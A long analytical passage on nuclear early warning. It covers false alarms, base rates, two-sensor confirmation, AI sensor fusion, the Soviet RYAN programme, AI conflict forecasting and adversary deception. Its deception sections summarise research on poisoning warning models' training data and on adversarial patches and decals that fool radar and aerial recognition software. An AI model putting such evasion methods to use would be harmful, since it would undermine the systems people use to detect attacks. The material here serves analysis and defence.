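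At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis, about as long as the military alert over Cuba, would bring about 21 display conferences on possible threats. For the estimate of an even chance of disaster to hold, about 1 in 30 of them would have to be severe enough to trigger an attack. In the published record, 1 in 167 reached even a Threat Assessment Conference. A crisis could well raise that share, since NORAD accepted weaker confirmation during crises, but the size of the increase can't be estimated from peacetime counts.

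An earlier paper by two of the three, Sennott and Crissey, counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if resolving one took too long. Marsh objected that people evaluate the data at every step and that only the president can order a launch.

Marsh calculates the risk under two policies. If a president were willing to launch on the evidence of one type of sensor, a dangerous false alarm would arise about once a year. If the president waited for two types to agree, a dangerous false alarm would require two separate false alarms to overlap for at least three minutes, the shortest time in which the United States could launch. For land-based missiles with a 30-minute flight, the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. With one false alarm a year, that would happen about once in 19,500 years.

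Marsh presents this as a minimum waiting time, but it holds only if the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that misled both types of sensor, the wait would fall to about a century.

### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology works because an event that fools one kind of sensor often doesn't fool the other. Sunlight can look like a rocket's exhaust, but it produces no radar echo. Radar can be fooled too. In 1960, echoes from the moon caused a radar in Greenland to give a false warning of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive.

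The Oregon radar's mistake on 3 October 1979 led to a 4 a.m. call to William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, about a submarine-launched missile off the coast. Odom called the experience "chilling" and said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). There was no burning missile motor for a satellite to detect.

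If a second sensor in the illustration has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the first and makes its errors independently, the two likelihood ratios multiply to about 98 million (9,900 × 9,900). When both sensors raise an alarm, the odds of attack rise from 1:364,999 to about 269:1, and the chance that the alarm is true is about 99.6%, compared with 2.6% for a single sensor. Both would raise a false alarm on the same day only about once in 274,000 years. However, a leader who waits for both sensors would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

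If one sensor raises an alarm and the other does not, although the missiles should be in the second sensor's view, the chance of attack falls from 1 in 38 to about 1 in 3,700. In an acute crisis, when the chance of attack before the alarm is 1 in 1,000 per day, the same disagreement would leave a 9% chance, which a leader might find hard to dismiss.

The second sensor also has to be working. By 2000, most of Russia's early-warning satellites had failed or were drifting. Forden and colleagues cite a US Congressional Budget Office estimate that the remaining ones could provide early warning for no more than 17 hours a day. Barrett and colleagues write that Russian procedure allows a "missile attack" signal based on radar alone, although the criteria for identifying targets may then be stricter.

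### Errors that mislead both sensors

A common-cause error occurs when a single fault or event makes two supposedly independent checks give wrong results at once. Even a small share of such errors greatly weakens the second check.

| Share of one sensor's false alarms that also mislead the other (illustration) | False alarms from both together | Chance that an alarm from both is true |
|---|---|---|
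| None, except by coincidence | one in 274,000 years | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | one in 25,000 years | 96% |
| 1% | one in 2,700 years | 73% |
| 10% | one in 270 years | 21% |
| All | one in 27 years | 2.6% |

When the share is above about 2.7%, an alarm from both sensors is more likely false than true. Testing could not show which row of the table applies to a real system, because one sensor in the illustration would take about 2,700 years to produce a hundred false alarms.

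The most obvious common cause is a real rocket that is not part of an attack, such as the Kuril missiles of March 1980. A second sensor can confirm that a missile has been launched, but officers must still consider its path, the number of missiles and the political situation to judge whether it is part of an attack. A missile launched in a test or exercise can therefore pass the two-sensor check.

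Shared equipment is another common cause. In 1980, the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts, as well as through NORAD. These direct feeds allowed SAC and the Pentagon to see that the missiles reported because of the faulty chip did not exist. Data from the other radars, including those that would confirm a land-based attack, went only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. A fault at NORAD could therefore have corrupted the data that the other command posts needed for a check.

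Coincidence could have a similar effect. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The sensors would then have detected real launches while the computers were reporting false ones.

Designers can remove some shared causes of false alarms without using a different physical principle. The Soviet Union added a second group of satellites that viewed the United States from other positions, and Forden and colleagues think one purpose may have been to prevent sunlight from causing false alarms in both groups at once. This arrangement protects against glare, but both groups still detect heat, and a flaw in shared software could affect both.

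### Combining the sensors with AI

AI could strengthen the check by comparing more sources than officers can examine in a few minutes. Software could continuously look for the clues that exposed the faulty chip, such as conflicting numbers at different command posts or displayed missiles that no sensor had detected.

Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert is false and present it to decision-makers. It would use evidence beyond the technical data, and developers would train it on past false alerts. Serious false alerts are rare, but the thousands of lesser ones could provide examples if the military has kept the data. Developers would also need to test the algorithm on simulated attacks, because software that was too good at explaining alerts away could dismiss a real one.

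Fusion can also extract more information from the same sensors. The two-sensor rule uses only whether each reading crossed its threshold, not how far above or below it was. In the illustration, software that combined the two readings perfectly would have a d′ of about 8.5, compared with 6.05 for one sensor. It could catch 99% of attacks with one false alarm in about 11 million years, while the two-sensor rule would catch 98% with one in 274,000 years.

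That advantage depends on how accurately the model represents harmless events, and using a single model for all the data creates a possible common cause of false alarms. Suppose that once a century the model misclassifies an unfamiliar event as an attack, and that nobody checks the sensors separately. The chance that its alarm is true would be only about 9%, however good the sensors were. Officers who treated the model's output as agreement between two independent sensors would think the chance was 99.6%.

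For the check to keep its value, at least two assessments must stay separate until the end, each using one type of sensor and its own software. A combined score can accompany them as advice, but it cannot count as an additional confirmation because it is based on the same data. That limit would apply to the "confidence-scored alerts" that the Pentagon wants from its planned system if satellite and radar data both go into the score. Even separate models could share errors if their developers trained them on the same simulated attacks.

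### China's early-warning safeguards

China now has both large early-warning radars and infrared satellites, so it could require both kinds of sensor to detect an attack before it retaliates. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think it probably has no such requirement and that it relies instead on technical means of reducing false alarms. The question has become more pressing because China is building the ability to strike back before the first warheads land.

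An analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, published in 2018, found that the writers, unlike US military analysts, worried mainly about missed threats. In 2025, a Chinese military source praised a research director in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

Studies by people linked to the Chinese military, including staff at a missile test complex, use machine learning to combine data from several sensors and determine whether an object is a ballistic missile. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Richter and Tom warn that a combined result can make it hard to trace a detection back to a particular type of sensor. Operators under pressure might then trust a high-confidence result without checking whether two separate systems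 agree.

There is also evidence of caution. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. A 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. In 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed that humans should remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But human control is a different safeguard from a second sensor, because the person in control may see only a single assessment that combines the sensors' data.

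Richter and Tom acknowledge that secrecy rules out high confidence and that research on fusion does not prove China lacks a two-sensor rule. They would change their assessment if they found separate AI models for each type of sensor, signs that fused results were only advisory, or political leaders discussing false alarms more. They found few such signs in Chinese military writing.

Richter and Tom's inference is plausible but fairly weak. Engineers publish papers about algorithms, while a government may keep its rules for nuclear retaliation secret, so we would expect to find few published rules whether or not China has them. A Chinese analyst who read only the Pentagon's request for fused alerts within five seconds might reach a similar conclusion about the United States. However, official US sources have described the two-sensor rule for decades, and Richter and Tom could find no published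 Chinese equivalent.

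## AI forecasts of attack from intelligence data

Forecasting an attack days or months ahead is much harder than detecting a launch, because preparations for war have no fixed signature like the heat of a rocket motor. Past surprise attacks are also few and varied. If the opponent has not yet decided whether to attack, even a complete copy of its plans would give only a probability. The Soviet Union tried to forecast an attack with spies and a computer more than forty years ago.

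### The Soviet RYAN programme

In May 1981, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers of a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. The search was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe how it worked in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, using files from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. The KGB catalogued 292 indicators in politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Officers watched the White House parking lot and checked supplies in blood banks. Some indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc would have prepared for war.

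By 1986, the Stasi could cover 226 of the indicators to some degree. Neither service seems to have ranked or weighted them, and Schaefer and colleagues find only a passing mention of the risk of false positives. With so many indicators, that risk was large. If each of the 226 appeared by chance on 1% of harmless days, independently of the others, at least one would appear on about nine harmless days out of ten.

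Real indicators are not independent, because one harmless event can set off many at once. In November 1983, the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Participants used a new message format and put on protective gear, and the wider manoeuvres that autumn included radio-silent flights carrying 16,000 American troops to Europe. All of these match entries in the KGB's catalogue of indicators. An analyst who counted them as separate pieces of evidence would have overstated the case for an attack, because they all came from related exercises.

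The reporting rules made false alarms more likely. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. Headquarters had in effect lowered the threshold for reporting and then treated the extra alarms as further evidence.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for the White House, describes a KGB computer model that used about 40,000 weighted elements to score Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100. KGB experts considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and 40 critical, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score dropping below 40.

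The KGB assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. That assumption was wrong or at least untested, so the model could have measured the balance of power perfectly and still given a false warning.

The programme's effect on Soviet leaders is uncertain. After more than 75 interviews, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the leaders' fear of attack was probably genuine and that US analysts had been wrong to dismiss it so confidently in 1984. But it called the model's influence on the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, "not clear", and found no evidence of military plans based on the model's scores. The board suspected that a computer's numbers appealed to leaders who had mostly trained as engineers.

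Soviet-side documents in a National Security Archive (2018) collection support Gordievsky's description of RYAN and show that worries about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff. A CIA article, also held by the Archive, called the fears exaggerated but "scarcely insane". Fischer, a retired CIA officer, is more sceptical. He quotes Yuri Andropov, who launched RYAN as head of the KGB, saying privately in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. RYAN probably reinforced an existing fear, but the public record does not show by how much.

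### Raven Sentry, Rhombus Power and "70% accurate"

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) cites two more recent systems as signs of what AI can do. The US military's Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and the company Rhombus Power reportedly used AI to predict Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The paper gives no base rate, false-alarm count or comparison forecast for either system.

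Taliban attacks were frequent, so Raven Sentry had a much higher base rate than a system that warns of attacks by major powers. Some of its predictions would have come true by chance. A fair test would compare its predictions with a forecast that recently attacked places will be attacked again.

Rhombus Power's software correctly predicted one invasion, and the value of that success depends on how many other invasions it predicted that never came. There was also a strong forecast to compare it with, because American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead, according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024).

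A single accuracy figure would not settle these questions. Suppose a developer advertises a system as "70% accurate" after testing it on 1,000 weekly forecasts, with attacks in 100 of those weeks. The claim could have at least three meanings. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Meaning of "70% accurate" | True warnings | False warnings | Missed attacks | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
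| 70% of all forecasts were right | 70 | 270 | 30 | 70% |
| The system caught 70% of attacks | 70 | 90 | 30 | 88% |
| 70% of warnings were true | 7 | 3 | 93 | 90.4% |
| For comparison: always say "no attack" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |

The first system is right less often than someone who always says "no attack", although it catches most attacks. The third gives the most believable warnings but misses nearly all attacks. The 90 false warnings in the second row are an assumption, and the developer's claim would be equally true with 9 or 900.

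The base rate matters even more when attacks are rare. If the illustrative warning system were right on only 70% of attack days and 70% of quiet days, about 1 in 156,000 alarms would be true.

### Conflict forecasts with published scores

The best public evidence comes from the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. Its researchers publish their forecasts and invite others to make more accurate ones.

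Here too, the base rate depends on the size of the area and the length of the period. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 13% of country-months had conflict deaths. ViEWS also divides Africa and the Middle East into squares about 55 km wide, and *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of square-months with deaths below 0.4%. Over a whole year, 40% of the world's countries had at least one conflict death, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). A forecaster could therefore make the same skill look very different by changing the area or the period.

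von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, compares a 2020 version of ViEWS with simpler and newer methods on data from 2016 to 2018. One measure is the area under the ROC curve. The other is average precision, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over different thresholds.

| Method | Area under ROC curve | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.5 | about 0.005 |
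| "No change" from the recent past | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| ViEWS | 0.921 | 0.272 |
| von der Maase's neural network | 0.907 | 0.304 |

On average, only about 27% of the squares that ViEWS flagged had deaths, although its area of 0.921 is close to a perfect score of 1. Its precision is still about fifty times that of guessing and twice that of assuming no change. The neural network has a lower area but higher precision, so which system looks better depends on the measure.

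Most of this skill seems to come from data on where people have been fighting. Von der Maase's network uses only data on past conflict, as does the model in *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), whose average precision of 0.27 nearly matched that of the best version of ViEWS. Such methods can help in deciding where to send aid, but they may be less useful for warning of a surprise attack, which breaks with the recent past.

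Forecasters have found sudden changes in conflict very hard to predict. In an earlier ViEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a forecast of no change, and they tended to miss conflicts in previously peaceful places. Mittermaier and colleagues write that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start.

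The next competition asked for a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. This is closer to what a warning officer needs, because an average of 1.2 deaths could mean a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 120. As of February 2025, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that ViEWS's own benchmark, Conflictology, was leading for both countries and squares. Still, there has been progress since the earlier competition. Mittermaier and colleagues' models beat benchmarks built from conflict history in nearly all tests on 2018–2023, and ranked first among the teams' entries for squares.

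*The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the Kenya-Somalia border in the first half of 2023. ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only 7 squares reached that level, so at least 12 of the predictions were false alarms. A rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted 8 such squares. The paper promotes ShapeFinder, so this example may not be typical.

### Language models as forecasters

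Language models can give a probability for almost any question, even when nobody has compiled a table of past cases. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has tested them in tournaments against professional human forecasters, without showing the models the professionals' answers. The professionals still did better in the spring 2026 tournament, but stronger models have appeared since, so that result may be out of date.

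These tournaments include a good comparison forecast, but they provide little evidence about forecasting rare attacks. The questions have to resolve within a few months and cover many subjects, so a bot can score well without having to forecast a surprise attack. The bots also give probabilities, which become alarms only when someone chooses a threshold, so the overall score doesn't count false alarms.

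Habits that help in a forecasting tournament could be harmful in warning. In a survey of bot makers from autumn 2025, winning bots that capped their forecasts, avoiding very high and very low probabilities, tended to do better than other winners. A floor of 1% would be reasonable for many questions, but in the illustration, where the daily chance of attack is 1 in 365,000, it would overstate that chance by a factor of 3,650. Common scoring rules would hardly penalise this error, because both forecasts get almost the same score when no attack happens.

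A model's forecast also depends on the information it has been given. A false report, like the one in 2026 about a Chinese ship, could raise its estimate of the likelihood of an attack as much as a true one.

### Whether better data could end surprise

Balakrishnan and colleagues, writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, agree that no current AI system can reliably predict geopolitical crises. They see more promise in using AI to track indicators of conflict risk across more data than analysts can read, and to set out quickly what might follow a shock. They compare these uses to monitoring dry wood and predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when someone will strike a match.

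Their plan starts with collecting data on tens of thousands of cases, including information on leaders' beliefs and habits of reasoning. Most existing collections hold a few dozen or a few hundred cases. Agencies would then use a set of specialised models, and eventually build one large simulation and run it thousands of times to show how conflicts might start. They also think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks, could improve warning considerably.

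In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2025), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts but not to end strategic surprise. He and Balakrishnan's team agree that data are scarce and that leaders' decisions are hard to model, but they disagree about how far anyone can overcome these limits.

Balakrishnan and colleagues see much of the problem as one of data and engineering, which governments can reduce by spending money. Brenner (2026) argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that more data would leave two problems unsolved. The first is that the future is not fixed, so the same situation can lead to different outcomes. The second is that governments react to forecasts and can change what happens, whereas people's reactions to a weather forecast don't change the weather.

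Balakrishnan and colleagues think generative AI is less prone to human biases and could suggest scenarios that analysts would overlook. Brenner replies that every way of organising information has biases. He argues that a more humanlike machine would have more biases and would defend its view persuasively. Even an unbiased forecast could fail if its reader had a closed mind, as he thinks Israel's intelligence chief did in 1973.

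Brenner's example from Cuba also shows the risk of relying on base rates. In 1962, the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over the island for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. A system that has learned only from history could make the same mistake when a rare event does happen.

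The ViEWS results support Brenner's view on the timing of outbreaks. They are weaker evidence about what intelligence agencies could do, because ViEWS has no access to intercepted messages or secret sources. Tens of thousands of new cases would probably improve forecasts of civil wars and coups, but hardly any of those cases could involve one nuclear power attacking another.

Brenner's argument is weaker against the more modest proposal of tracking indicators, which does not require predicting the moment of attack. RYAN also tracked indicators, but its main fault, which more data would not have fixed, was that its analysts did not know how often each sign appeared when no attack was coming. An AI tracker could calculate these rates automatically for signs that agencies have recorded over many years.

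### Warnings that change the outcome

When a government mobilises its forces in response to a true warning and the adversary calls off the attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. If 10 of 20 warnings concern real plans and the response prevents 6 of those attacks, the record will show 4 true warnings and 16 false ones. The apparent positive predictive value is then 20%, although the real value is 50%.

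Researchers call this a self-defeating prediction, and it can corrupt an AI system's training data. If developers label the six cancelled attacks as peaceful outcomes, the software will learn to treat the signs that preceded them as harmless. Hegre and colleagues note that organisations use conflict forecasts partly to encourage prevention, but they think reducing the harm from a conflict is a more realistic aim.

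The same uncertainty can protect a bad forecaster, because an agency can defend almost any false alarm by saying that its warning deterred the enemy. Evidence from inside the other government could sometimes show whether it did, but that evidence may take decades to appear.

A warning can also help cause the attack. During the Able Archer 83 exercise, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of unusual Soviet activity and did not respond. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought this was the right decision, though the officers had made it on instinct. If they had raised their own alert, the KGB would have had real American preparations to report.

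Brenner applies a related problem, Handel's paradox, to Pearl Harbor. An attack can look so risky that the defender thinks it unlikely and does not prepare, which makes it less risky for the attacker. This complicates the base-rate argument because a low estimate of the chance of attack may be accurate while the defender is on guard but become too low once the defender relies on it.

### Why warning is seldom unambiguous

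Military planners often hope for an "unambiguous warning", a sign so clear that everyone will recognise it. Copple describes a meeting at which US officers spent more than 90 minutes trying to define the term and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

Before the war of October 1973, Israel expected 48 hours of clear warning from Egypt. Its intelligence chief watched Egyptian airfields, because Egyptian doctrine called for a large bombing campaign at the start of a war. Egypt had judged that it would lose too many aircraft in such a campaign and planned to cross the Suez Canal with ground forces instead.

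The troops near the canal were a real sign of the coming attack, but they were weak evidence. Egypt had held yearly exercises there since the late 1960s, partly to make the troops' presence seem normal, and had not invaded after any of them. Someone counting past cases would naturally have assumed this was another exercise.

More information does not always remove doubt about whether an attack is coming. In November 1941, the US Navy warned its forces of a possible Japanese attack, but analysts in Hawaii expected it in Malaya. An hour before the raid on Pearl Harbor, radar operators reported approaching aircraft, which an officer took for American bombers. In 2022, Russia set up field hospitals near Ukraine days before invading, but Germany and France did not believe it would attack. Israeli officials had seen Hamas's attack plan long before October 2023 and dismissed it as "aspirational".

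*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists four conditions that help surprise succeed: deception, a belief that the event cannot happen, leaders who are busy with other matters, and barriers between organisations. AI could help most with the last by combining fragments of information from different offices, if those offices give it access. It can do less about leaders who receive a warning and do not believe it.

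Copple's cases all ended in attack, which makes the missed signs look clearer than they were. A fair test would also count the times when troops gathered, diplomats left or armies set up hospitals, but no war followed.

Copple recommends that military plans rely on ambiguous warning and the adversary's readiness for war. That would save time but mean acting on more false alarms, so the first responses would have to be mild. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board similarly proposed that analysts set out in their reports each plausible explanation of the evidence, with a rough probability and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, analysts could have judged that Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda and still advised caution, because being wrong could have done so much harm.

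## Deception by an adversary or a third party

A warning system's error rates are measured on days when nobody is trying to fool it. In 1983, sunlight happened to reach a Soviet satellite's detectors and caused a false alarm, but an opponent who has studied a system can look for its weaknesses and choose when to exploit them. A system may therefore have gone twenty years without a false alarm only because nobody tried to cause one.

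In the autumn of 1950, large Chinese armies crossed into Korea mostly unnoticed by UN forces. They moved at night and hid by day, and they knew the patterns of UN reconnaissance flights. However good the flights' record of finding troops was, it did not apply to troops who knew their routine.

### Four aims of deception

An opponent can have four different aims, and each one distorts a different part of the calculation.

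| Aim | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an attack | The hit rate falls | Silence is less reassuring |
| Provoke a false alarm | The false-alarm rate rises | An alarm is less believable |
| Raise so many alarms that people ignore them | People respond less, or later | A true alarm comes too late |
| Corrupt the data a model learns from | Either rate, or both | Measured error rates are wrong |

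Hiding attacks has little effect on how believable an alarm is. In the illustration, if an opponent could hide half of all attacks from a single sensor, the chance that an alarm is true would fall only from 2.6% to 1.3%. The effect is larger on days without an alarm. In an acute crisis, when the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 per day, the chance of an attack on such a day would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

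An opponent can also hide an attack by giving people a harmless explanation for what the sensors detect. Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, then at the US National Defense University, imagine an adversary persuading warning officers that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite (*Bolt Out of the Blue*, War on the Rocks). Officers who think a surprise attack very unlikely would readily believe this. Nuño and Standley add that officers will hesitate to declare an emergency after a run of false alarms if they don't know that the enemy arranged them.

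### A limit on how far an alarm can be believed

Suppose that on any day without an attack there is a probability q that someone fakes the full signature of one, meaning everything the system checks before it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate then can't be lower than q, however good the sensors are, so

likelihood ratio ≤ hit rate ÷ q

In the illustration, an alarm from two independent sensors is 99.6% likely to be true if there is no deception. If q, the daily chance of a fake that triggers both sensors, is 1 in 100,000 (about one fake in 274 years), the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 98,000, and the chance that the alarm is true falls to about 21%. Perfect sensors would barely raise that figure. Nearly all the false alarms would be fakes, because the two sensors so rarely give a false alarm together by accident.

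The same faking probability lowers the chance that a single-sensor alarm is true only from 2.6% to 2.4%, because accidents already cause ten times as many false alarms as fakes would. Deception therefore most reduces the reliability of the alarms that leaders have the best reason to trust. For an alarm from both sensors to be 90% likely to be true, full fakes would have to occur less than once in about 9,500 years.

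There is good reason to think q is small. Convincing a nuclear power that it is under attack is extremely dangerous for whoever seems to be attacking, so an adversary would need a strong motive to try it. But nobody can measure q, and it probably isn't constant, because a deceiver can choose when to act. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 per day and q stays the same, an alarm from both sensors is 99% likely to be true. If q also rises to 1 in 1,000, the alarm is only about 50% likely to be true.

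### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

From 1968, Egypt held exercises near the Suez Canal each spring and autumn, the classic case of wearing down a defender. According to Ahram Online's *Fifty years on*, an Egyptian account, Egypt wanted Israel to put its forces on alert periodically until it grew used to the exercises.

In April 1973, an Israeli spy close to Egypt's president warned that war would begin in mid-May. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, Israeli military intelligence judged the probability of attack "very low", but the army called up some reservists and moved a few units forward. No attack came. When the Egyptian exercise ended, much of the artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the Suez Canal.

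The exercise that covered the real attack began on 1 October. Egypt had mobilised about 140,000 reservists a few days earlier, and it released many of them on 4 October, as it would have in a routine exercise. Israeli lookouts could see Egyptian soldiers swimming and fishing in the canal. Egypt also deceived most of its own army, so a spy among the ordinary officers would sincerely have reported an exercise. Israel later surveyed 4,000 prisoners and found only one who had known on 3 October that war would start on the 6th, while 95% had learned of it on the morning of the 6th.

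On 3 October, the head of research at military intelligence told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the risk of war was low and reminded her that his service had been right in May. An analysis published by RIEAS, a research institute in Athens, concludes that earlier false alarms had conditioned Israel to ignore what was happening.

Conditioning is probably only part of the explanation. The intelligence chiefs were already sceptical when they dismissed the warning in May, and the false alarm gave their next reassurance more weight by proving them right. The Brookings account attributes the failure mainly to their fixed belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could overcome Israel's air superiority. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but Israel's leaders did not know this. Israel also got some benefit from the May alert,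 which it used to set up a new armoured division and move supplies closer to the front.

Even a simple count of past exercises did not justify ignoring this one. About ten had passed without an attack. Barrett and colleagues estimate the probability of an event that has not happened in n trials as 1/(n + 2), which gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next exercise was cover for an attack. At those odds, missing an attack had to be more than 11 times as harmful as a needless call-up for calling up the reserves to be worthwhile, and it surely was.

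Other signs also pointed to war. Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 in May. On 5 October, Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of diplomats and advisers from Egypt and Syria, which would have made no sense if Egypt were only holding an exercise.

### Corrupting what a model learns

Software trained on data from the same years could have made the same mistake, even without alarm fatigue. Its records would have accurately shown each exercise as troops massing at the canal with no attack.

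Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from, for example by hacking in and inserting false records. An opponent can have a similar effect without touching the data by changing its own behaviour, because warning software learns what is normal partly from that behaviour. Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, warns that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data creates an opportunity to use data corruption as a military strategy.

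Suppose the developers in the illustration adjust the threshold every few years to keep false alarms at one in 27 years. If the opponent's exercises come to look more like real attacks, the harmless curve moves closer to the attack curve, and the developers raise the threshold to compensate. A move of one standard deviation lowers the hit rate from 99% to 91%, and a move of two standard deviations lowers it to 63%. The developers would not notice the loss, because they can measure only the false-alarm rate, which has stayed the same.

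### Experiments on fooling recognition software

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model err, often in details that a person would hardly notice. Recent experiments mostly involve images of vehicles and other objects, so they are more relevant to intelligence warning, where software might count tanks or missile launchers, than to detecting missiles in flight.

Several of these experiments use radar images, which people find harder to interpret than photographs. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates an attacker who places objects on and near a tank to mislead recognition software. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a single method of tampering made the software miss some real objects, report some false ones, or detect objects with much lower confidence, depending on the image. Similar techniques could therefore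 hide an attack or provoke a false alarm.

Results are much weaker for attacks that must work in the physical world. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs to fool software that analyses aerial images. They used only colours that their printer could reproduce and detail that would still be visible from altitude. In simulation, none of the four vehicle-detection programs performed more than 2.6 percentage points worse with these decals than with a control decal of the same size. Much of the apparent effect on these programs came from having anything on the roof, whatever its design.

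When Shrestha and colleagues printed the decals and photographed them, they detected no effect. But the test was too small to rule out the simulated success rate of 12.1%, since it could only exclude rates above 13.3%. They cite two earlier studies that also found physical attacks on overhead imagery much harder than digital ones, and another that found the attack did carry over to real cars. A state with more money and a copy of the software might do better, but a success rate measured on image files is a poor guide to how well an army's painted patterns would work.

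### Decoys that exploit base-rate neglect

A deceiver can also target the person interpreting the evidence. *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers* (Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 33 skilled hackers, most of them working professionals. Each spent two one-hour sessions trying to steal particular files from a simulated company network.

The network had two servers with security holes. One ran faulty software recent enough to be plausible on an up-to-date machine. The other ran faulty software so old or unusual that it looked out of place, which should have made the hackers suspect a trap. In one of the two sessions, that server also held about 20 decoy files that resembled the target.

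The median number of interactions with the suspicious server rose from 40 to 104 when the decoy files were present. Defenders know that no legitimate user would touch such a server, so every interaction makes an intruder easier to catch. The hackers knew that such servers were rare. In a later survey of 23 of them, the typical estimate was that only 20 to 50 of every 1,000 updated servers would have the two oddest programs.

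Even with the decoys, the hackers stole about as many real files as before. It is also unclear how much base-rate neglect contributed to the time they wasted. The out-of-place software was there in both sessions and only the decoy files changed, so the hackers may have spent more time where there was more to find. Their scores on a standard test of base-rate neglect also did not predict who would fall for the decoys. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The experiment is better evidence that attractive decoys waste experts' time than that they do so through base-rate neglect.

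### Synthetic images and the doubt they cause

Making a fake satellite picture used to take some skill. In July 2026, Google added an AI feature to its satellite images. *Google adds AI to satellite images, raising fears of deepfakes* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports alarm among journalists and analysts who rely on such images, and describes an AI-generated view of fires on and around Kharg Island in Iran. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) is just as critical.

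Fakes already appear in wars. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) describes AI-generated videos that Russian sources used to claim territory their forces had not taken. *Not Only Missiles and Aircraft* (2026, in Hebrew), from the Israeli news site ynet, reports manipulated satellite images and decoy targets in the war between Israel, the United States and Iran.

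These fakes were made for the public, and a warning centre with its own satellites doesn't need to trust pictures from social media. The risk is greater for analysts who use open sources and for software that combines public and secret feeds into one score.

Fakes also weaken genuine evidence. Alimardani and Rigot argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented facts with lasting doubt. The easier it is to fake a picture of missile launchers leaving their base, the lower the picture's likelihood ratio, even if it is real. A government preparing an attack could benefit from that doubt without faking anything.

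### Whether a third party could start a nuclear war

A "catalytic war" is a war between two states that a third party provokes. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. James Johnson argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Modern War Institute) that AI makes this kind of war more plausible, because a group without nuclear weapons could provoke one by faking convincing evidence.

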